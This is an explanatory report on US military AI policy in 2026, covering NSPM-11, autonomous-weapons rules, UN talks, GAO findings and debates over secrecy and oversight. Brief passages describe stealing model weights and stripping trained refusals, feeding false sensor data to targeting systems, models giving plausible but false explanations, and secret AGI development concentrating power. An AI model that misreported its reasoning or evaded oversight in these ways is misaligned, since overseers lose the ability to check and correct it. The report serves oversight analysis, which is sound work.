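The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The new version must promote the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

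The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition. The memorandum mentions "human oversight" only once, in a passage accusing America's competitors of neglecting it.

The memorandum is much more specific about suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had accused Anthropic of wanting this power. The rule protects officers from losing a model during an operation, but it does not give them more time or better evidence when they review a target.

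The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published an updated directive, so outsiders could not tell whether the update would keep the human judgment standard or the senior review. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the update without publishing it. Congress is better placed to find out, because a law for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

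EPIC, an American privacy group, accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped to write the Biden administration's policies and also worked on the experiments on aircraft identification, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". He has a good case based on the text, which still calls for testing and reliability, but much depends on the directive, which the public has not seen.

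Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in June how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including by semi-autonomous weapons. He also warned that such an accident could lead another country to restrict US access to bases or airspace. That possibility would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily deployed system into attacking the wrong target. The enemy might be able to do so with just a false radar signal, without breaking into the system's network.

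### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April the Pentagon also revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. The new version is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg obtained the new version, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report.

A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", where a person initiates actions. It predicts a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

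The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and an appendix says that automation cannot replace human thinking. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI but does not provide them.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter concerns the future. But the published directive does not require a human in the loop for every such decision, and it allows senior officials to approve weapons that can attack without a person authorizing each strike.

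Patriot batteries have had an automatic mode for decades, so the official's statement is true only if "critical operational decisions" excludes the decision to fire a Patriot missile. He did not define the phrase, so an outsider who found a case with no human in the loop could be told that the decision was not critical.

AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit. He said people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". If nobody approves the individual attacks, that confidence has to come from testing before deployment and accurate records afterwards.

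The Pentagon is also planning a new headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin work by 1 October 2027. Congress must pass a law to create it, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. People steer many of today's drones remotely, so the command will not necessarily field autonomous weapons. If it does, the reviewers could have many more cases to decide and more pressure to decide them quickly.

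### What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress uses the annual defence act to set rules for the Pentagon.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2024 act | Law | A briefing for the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 |
| Fiscal 2025 act | Law | Annual reports to those committees, until the end of 2029, on lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys |
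| Fiscal 2026 act, waivers | Law | Written notice to the committees within 30 days of each waiver |
| Fiscal 2026 act, AI models | Law | A standard assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems by January 2028 |
| House draft for fiscal 2027 | Bill | A new policy within a year, with procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends a use of force |
| Senate committee draft for fiscal 2027 | Bill | Human supervision, a way to stop the system and records of how it selected targets |

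The rule on waivers is the strongest of the enacted provisions on autonomous weapons. According to ETO AGORA, which summarises AI laws, each waiver notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The main notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. Members of Congress could therefore question a waiver while it was still in force. They would find it harder to discover that officials had wrongly labelled a weapon semi-autonomous, because semi-autonomous weapons need no waiver.

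Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the law does not require another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. They suggest that Congress should ask for one, along with regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

The assessment of AI models is important because it applies to targeting software that the directive largely does not cover. However, it is limited to systems with at least 500 users a year, so it could exclude a powerful model that 40 officers use to choose targets. Congress also did not set a minimum standard of performance. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to write the assessment method, and if it updates its models as quickly as Hegseth wants, it may have replaced the current ones several times by then.

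The same act required a committee of senior officials to be set up by 1 April 2026 to prepare the Pentagon for more advanced AI. At the end of June, no public document showed whether the committee existed. The law did not require the Pentagon to tell anyone, so Congress would not have known about a missed deadline unless someone there asked.

The Senate draft would do more to help people detect violations. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require systems to record the data and logic they used to select targets, and it would create a repository of failures and near misses. After a strike on a school, an investigator could see what the software had recommended and why. The draft would also write the senior review into law, so the Pentagon could not abolish it by revising its own directive.

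The Senate committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI. It would also give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. The Pentagon would keep the records, so their value to outsiders would depend on who could obtain them. The final text could be quite different from either draft.

### The United Nations draft

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule.

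The central concern, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, is that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns that this makes it hard to obey the rules that protect civilians. It wants binding limits, as does UN secretary-general António Guterres, who in 2023 called for a treaty by 2026.

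A group of government experts met in March and again from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to agree on a text. The draft would have required a person to verify a target identified by AI before a strike. It also called for weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably" and for states to consider the ethics of using AI in combat. Near the end of the talks, the American and Russian delegations got all of these provisions removed, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. The headline is misleading because the draft was not yet binding.

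The experts then adopted the weakened text by consensus. It defines lethal autonomous weapons, after years of argument among states over the definition, but leaves open whether any future agreement would be legally binding. The text was not public at first, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*.

The published accounts do not detail the American or Russian reasons for each deletion. In earlier rounds, both governments argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. The United States also argued that more precise weapons can spare civilians, a claim that Trump's June memorandum repeats.

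The argument from existing law has some merit. Attacking civilians deliberately is illegal whatever weapon the attacker uses, and a court can consider who died even if it does not understand the software. But the law of war does not specify how carefully a person must check a target that a machine has chosen, and a court may still need evidence about the software to establish whether an attack was deliberate, careless or accidental.

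The United States also had a practical reason to oppose a human check before every strike, because the rule could have prevented ships and air-defence batteries from firing automatically at incoming missiles. The negotiators could have exempted those defences, much as Directive 3000.09 exempts them from senior review. Removing "reliably" is harder to justify, since the US memorandum signed three months earlier requires military AI to be reliable. The United States may have objected less to the standard than to letting other governments judge its compliance.

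Even the original draft would probably not have covered systems like Lavender. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against confusing software that helps people identify targets with weapons that attack by themselves. A treaty limited to weapons that attack by themselves would leave the same gap as the US directive, because an army could comply by adding a person who approved everything the software proposed.

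### The November review conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, called for one year of negotiations on a binding agreement that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

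About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia raised procedural objections. Delegates argued for hours over a few words before the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

They agreed to keep working until 2028 on a possible agreement, without promising that it would be binding. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called this an important achievement. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, considered it a significant step but admitted it fell short of what Guterres had wanted. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

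A binding treaty would be hard to verify for much the same reason as the nuclear pledges. A software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous. A treaty could require armies to keep records of each attack and show them to independent investigators, who could then check suspicious strikes afterwards, but governments would probably resist this.

Some observers and former military officials think states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could block them. Governments created the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions this way, but the United States and Russia have joined neither.

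## Secrecy and oversight of military AI in the United States

Without a binding treaty, checks on how the Pentagon uses AI come mostly from within the United States, from members of Congress, auditors, judges, inspectors general and reporters. Much of the information they need is secret. Whether secrecy helps or hinders control depends on what is secret and who can still see it.

### What secrecy protects

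The Pentagon has good reason to hide the weaknesses of its AI models. If an enemy learned that an American image-recognition model usually misses launchers under one kind of netting, it could buy that netting. The Pentagon also has good reason to hide which sensors and sources feed a targeting system, because an enemy that knew could supply one of them with false data.

Model weights need even stronger protection, because anyone who stole them could run the model on their own computers, remove its trained refusals and try millions of inputs until some fooled it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five levels of security against them. They judged that AI companies could not yet reach the top level, which would stop most attacks by the most capable governments, and that they would probably need government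 help to do so.

Companies have since strengthened their defences. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data could leave the computers that hold its model weights. Because the wefights are stored in large files, slow transfers give staff time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days.

An air gap is a stronger version of the same defence, but it protects only the copy behind it. A spy who wanted a commercial model that the Pentagon uses would probably try the developer's connected computers first. The air gap matters more for a model whose weights exist only on classified networks, such as one trained on secret documents.

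The Pentagon could protect all of this and still publish a good deal that would be of little use to an enemy. For example, it could report how long officers usually spend on each target, and how often a model is wrong overall without revealing which pictures it gets wrong.

Defenders of secrecy can also reply that a few trusted people can, in principle, examine a secret system on the public's behalf. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has staff with security clearances. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is the public version of a report it issued a month earlier that included sensitive details. Congressional committees receive classified briefings, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews secret surveillance.

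### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former government lawyer, doubts that these overseers can do their job when AI is involved. She explains why in her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, which she discussed with Alan Rozenshtein in a podcast of the same name (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025).

The first black box is government secrecy. Democracies make many national security decisions in secret because their adversaries would also learn anything they told the public. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to know whether officials are acting lawfully and competently, to make them justify their decisions, and to hold them responsible for mistakes. Deeks focuses on these procedural values because people who disagree about what the government should do may still agree on them.

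Secrecy can also make decisions worse, since fewer people can spot an error. In Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, Deeks cites the Gulf of Tonkin incident. The White House reported a North Vietnamese attack on two American destroyers, and the report was false. She thinks that if more officials and members of Congress had known the truth, Congress would probably not have given President Johnson such broad authority to use force.

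The public therefore relies on oversight by people whom the government allows to see classified information, such as members of Congress, judges, government lawyers and inspectors general. Most of them see only part of this information. For example, a Justice Department lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets would not learn about counter-terrorism operations.

The second black box is the AI model. Its developers can see its inputs and outputs but struggle to trace how it produced a particular answer. The model can generate an explanation, which may be plausible but false.

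When officials use such a model in secret, the few people with clearance may still be unable to judge it. A lawyer who has to decide whether an operation is legal may not be able to trace the model's training data, especially if a contractor trained the model. Members of Congress may not know why a weapon failed, how autonomous it was, or whether an AI tool helped to write an intelligence report. In her review of the book, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, notes that Congress may not even know which incidents to investigate (Patel, 2025).

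Rozenshtein objected that people also invent reasons for their decisions, sometimes without realising it. Deeks replied that Congress can summon a cabinet secretary and keep asking questions until the answers make sense, which would be harder with a machine.

Investigators can run a model repeatedly on the same file, changing one detail at a time to see when its answer changes, but they cannot rerun an officer's decision. To do this they need the exact version of the model, the original data and permission to use both. A model's opacity therefore matters more when secrecy limits who can test it.

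### Deeks's remedies and Patel's objections

Most of Deeks's remedies adapt tools that Congress already has. She proposes a law to restrict high-risk national security AI and ban AI from nuclear command and control. Agencies would have to report on their use of AI much as they now report covert operations and risky cyberattacks. Certain AI decisions would require a notice like the one a president must send Congress after ordering troops into combat. A joint House-Senate committee would specialise in AI.

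Deeks also wants "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI. The military would explain why it uses AI in its decisions, how it obeys international law, and perhaps how it trains people to avoid automation bias. She cites Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons as an example of this openness. She also proposes an expert board with access to secrets to inspect AI programmes. She thinks technology companies, allies and state governments could sometimes act as checks too.

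Patel agrees that reports to Congress would be an improvement, but she doubts that the existing reporting models fit. A covert operation is a distinct event that an official can report, while a system that supports commanders on a battlefield may run continuously. Congress would have to decide which of the system's outputs it wants reported. Patel also asks whether members and their staff have the expertise to understand the reports, and in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks acknowledges that Congress is thinly staffed.

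Congress could avoid part of this problem by requiring the military to notify the committees whenever it had reason to believe that a strike on a target nominated or ranked by software had killed civilians. This rule would have covered the strike on the school in Minab, and nobody would have had to search Maven's everyday output to find it.

Patel warns that the military's public explanations could turn out to be boilerplate. She proposes adding specific disclosures, including public summaries of the lists of high-impact AI systems that President Biden told national security agencies to compile in 2024. Her best evidence that more openness is possible comes from the surveillance court. Congress required officials to consider releasing the court's most important opinions, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some long-hidden programmes work and whether agencies obeyed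 the rules.

Patel also wants Congress to set minimum staffing levels for oversight offices and let their staff report directly to its committees. Agencies' chief AI officers currently have to both promote AI and check that it is safe. Splitting these duties would remove the conflict between them, but she recognises that it might isolate the people checking safety from those doing the work.

She strongly supports an independent board, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes. Such bodies are fragile. In January 2025 President Trump removed that board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

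Patel did not expect AI companies to restrain the government, because they were urging it to adopt their products. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop its two limits is a partial counterexample. The refusal made the dispute public, but the Pentagon then replaced Claude.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a related argument in *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. Kokotajlo expects a company that builds AGI to be tempted to keep it secret for months while using it to build even stronger systems.

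He sees two dangers. The first is that a small, isolated group would have to judge whether the system was safe without the many outside researchers who might notice a mistake. The second is that the few people who controlled the system could gain enormous power before anyone else knew there was something to oppose. He wants developers to tell the public what their strongest systems can do and why they believe those systems are safe.

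One reply is that such announcements would also inform rivals, who might then hurry to catch up or try harder to steal the weights. This is a good reason to withhold technical methods, but a weaker one to withhold evidence about safety. Another reply is that the government could give independent experts clearances to test the system in secret. This would help with the first danger if the experts were numerous and free to disagree. It would help less with the second, because the officials who controlled the system could also control the experts' access.

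The argument about outside researchers applies only partly to military AI today. Most models on classified networks are versions of commercial products, so millions of customers have had a chance to find their common faults. But those customers do not ask a model to interpret radar tracks or summarise target files. A model trained on classified data would have no public users, so Kokotajlo's first danger would apply to it almost fully.

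### The watchdog's survey of ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, offers some evidence about how well the Pentagon's internal checks work. It examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for it, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort.

GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the military services, two intelligence agencies and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

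Six of the ten officials who answered said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a story from the American broadcaster NPR. A careful team will find some risk in almost any military system, so the four teams that had identified none may deserve more attention than the six that did.

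Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Responsible AI tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that their projects had no requirements matching the tenets. This suggests that nobody had written the tenets into the specifications, which is a weaker finding than a violation. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction.

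Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment, and three did not know. Those three answers are the most worrying in the survey because a model can pass its tests and then fail when the terrain or the enemy's equipment changes. An officer relying on it may not find out unless somebody tracks its errors.

As GAO cautioned, its sample of ten projects is too small to describe the whole Pentagon. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3% of them. Three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65% even if GAO had picked the projects at random, which it did not. Officials were also describing their own work, and some projects were at an early stage.

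The survey also cannot show whether Hegseth's AI strategy made monitoring better or worse, because officials filled it in between June and August 2025, months before the strategy ordered them to move faster. GAO did update its summaries of the projects to March 2026.

In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that three had been filled by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI plan were still unfinished.

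The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because staff were busy with other tasks, such as guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said that during this gap they ran into problems that collaboration could have helped to solve. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but by 22 October it had done neither.

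Hegseth's strategy also changed the Pentagon's definition of Responsible AI. GAO writes that it now involves using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. A project could therefore come closer to meeting the definition by dropping a supplier's restrictions, without testing the model any more carefully.

### Classified projects and the AI inventory

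Congress cannot oversee AI systems it doesn't know about. In its 2022 report, GAO found that the Pentagon's first inventory of AI activities left out classified ones. Officials said they would deal with the omission in later stages. GAO has since closed its recommendation about the inventory because the Pentagon produced a plan with milestones, but the plan doesn't show that the inventory now includes classified projects.

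The public record doesn't show whether the gap remains. Officials who gave the figure of 378 projects said they were still seeking information and that the real total was probably higher. Published accounts of the count don't specify whether it includes classified work. The Pentagon is also exempt from the requirement that other federal agencies submit inventories of their AI uses, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI.

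The Pentagon's AI inventory is incomplete, probably because nobody has finished the work. Hundreds of offices buy or build AI, and the Pentagon has struggled to settle who is responsible for what. GAO asked it in 2022 to define those responsibilities, and in August 2026 officials estimated that they would finish in April 2027. The need for secrecy is a poor explanation for the gaps. A complete public list would help foreign spies decide which projects to attack, but the Pentagon could give the defence committees a classified list and publish only the totals for each category, such as intelligence analysis or target selection.

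### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to oversee realistic trials of new weapons and give lawmakers an independent opinion of the results. The office can examine classified systems, so it is the kind of overseer that defenders of secrecy rely on.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services run most weapon trials themselves, so the Pentagon could reasonably ask whether the office duplicated some of their work. But the services also want their own weapons to succeed, and an outside office has less reason to overlook a bad result.

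The office's workload has not shrunk to match. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) found that the Pentagon's testing policies fell short of methods that leading companies use, such as testing a product repeatedly as it develops. This supports Hegseth's view that testing needed reform, but GAO recommended involving testers earlier and more often. The Pentagon planned for the reduced office to help rewrite the policies by the end of 2026. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would add to the office's work on military AI.

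There is no public evidence that the cuts caused a particular AI system to fail, but they probably make such a failure harder to catch. A tank changes little in the year after its trials, but a new version of a model can behave differently from the one testers approved. If the Pentagon installs new models within 30 days of their release, as Hegseth wants, the office will have more to test and less time to do it.

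### Which problems secrecy causes

Publishing more information would solve some of these problems and barely affect others.

| Problem | Main cause | Most direct remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Pentagon is withholding its report on the Minab school strike | Secrecy | Publish an unclassified version |
| Tools for checking AI are missing on a classified network | Isolation | Approve the tools and install them there |
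| The Air Force cannot see how suppliers' models work | Commercial secrecy | Require access for testers in the contract |
| Seven of ten oversight posts were empty | Staffing | Hire people |
| The test office lost half its staff | Staffing | Restore the posts or reduce its duties |
| Staff may not have rechecked old targets in Iran | Haste and staffing | Delay targets that nobody has checked |
| Three officials were unsure about monitoring | Unclear | Make a monitoring plan a condition of deployment |

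*Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the replies to GAO's survey that are the source of the second and third rows. A Marine Corps official said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The separation that protects a model from outsiders thus also kept out the software that staff would use to check it. An Air Force official complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Deeks's two boxes have a commercial counterpart, because a company may keep its methods secret even from a customer with every security clearance.

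Most of the weaknesses that GAO found, such as an empty post, would exist even if every document were public. Secrecy may help them last, because officials face less pressure to fix what voters and reporters cannot see. However, the Pentagon still had not made the changes a week after GAO published its findings, though it had accepted them. Critics can use published findings, but someone with power over budgets or jobs still has to act. In September, before GAO published its findings, three senators complained in a letter that agencies had put rapid adoption of AI ahead of "effective governance".

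The harm from secrecy is clearest after a mistake. The families of the children killed in Minab have received no official explanation, and officers elsewhere may be relying on Maven for warnings it does not provide. A redacted report could correct both problems without revealing to Iran how the United States finds its targets.

The Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote in October 2026 that outdated procedures had led to incorrect classifications and trapped "vital data in stovepipes", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An earlier Air Force notice mentioned high error rates and frequent overclassification. Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools to help with classification, starting within 180 days. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the Pentagon's single reference for all original classification decisions.

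An AI tool that classifies documents consistently could release information that tired officials would have withheld. But if its developers train it on past decisions, it may learn to overclassify too, and officials may accept its labels without checking them. The Pentagon could test the tool by having experienced reviewers classify a random sample of documents before they see its answers, then publish how often they disagree with it.
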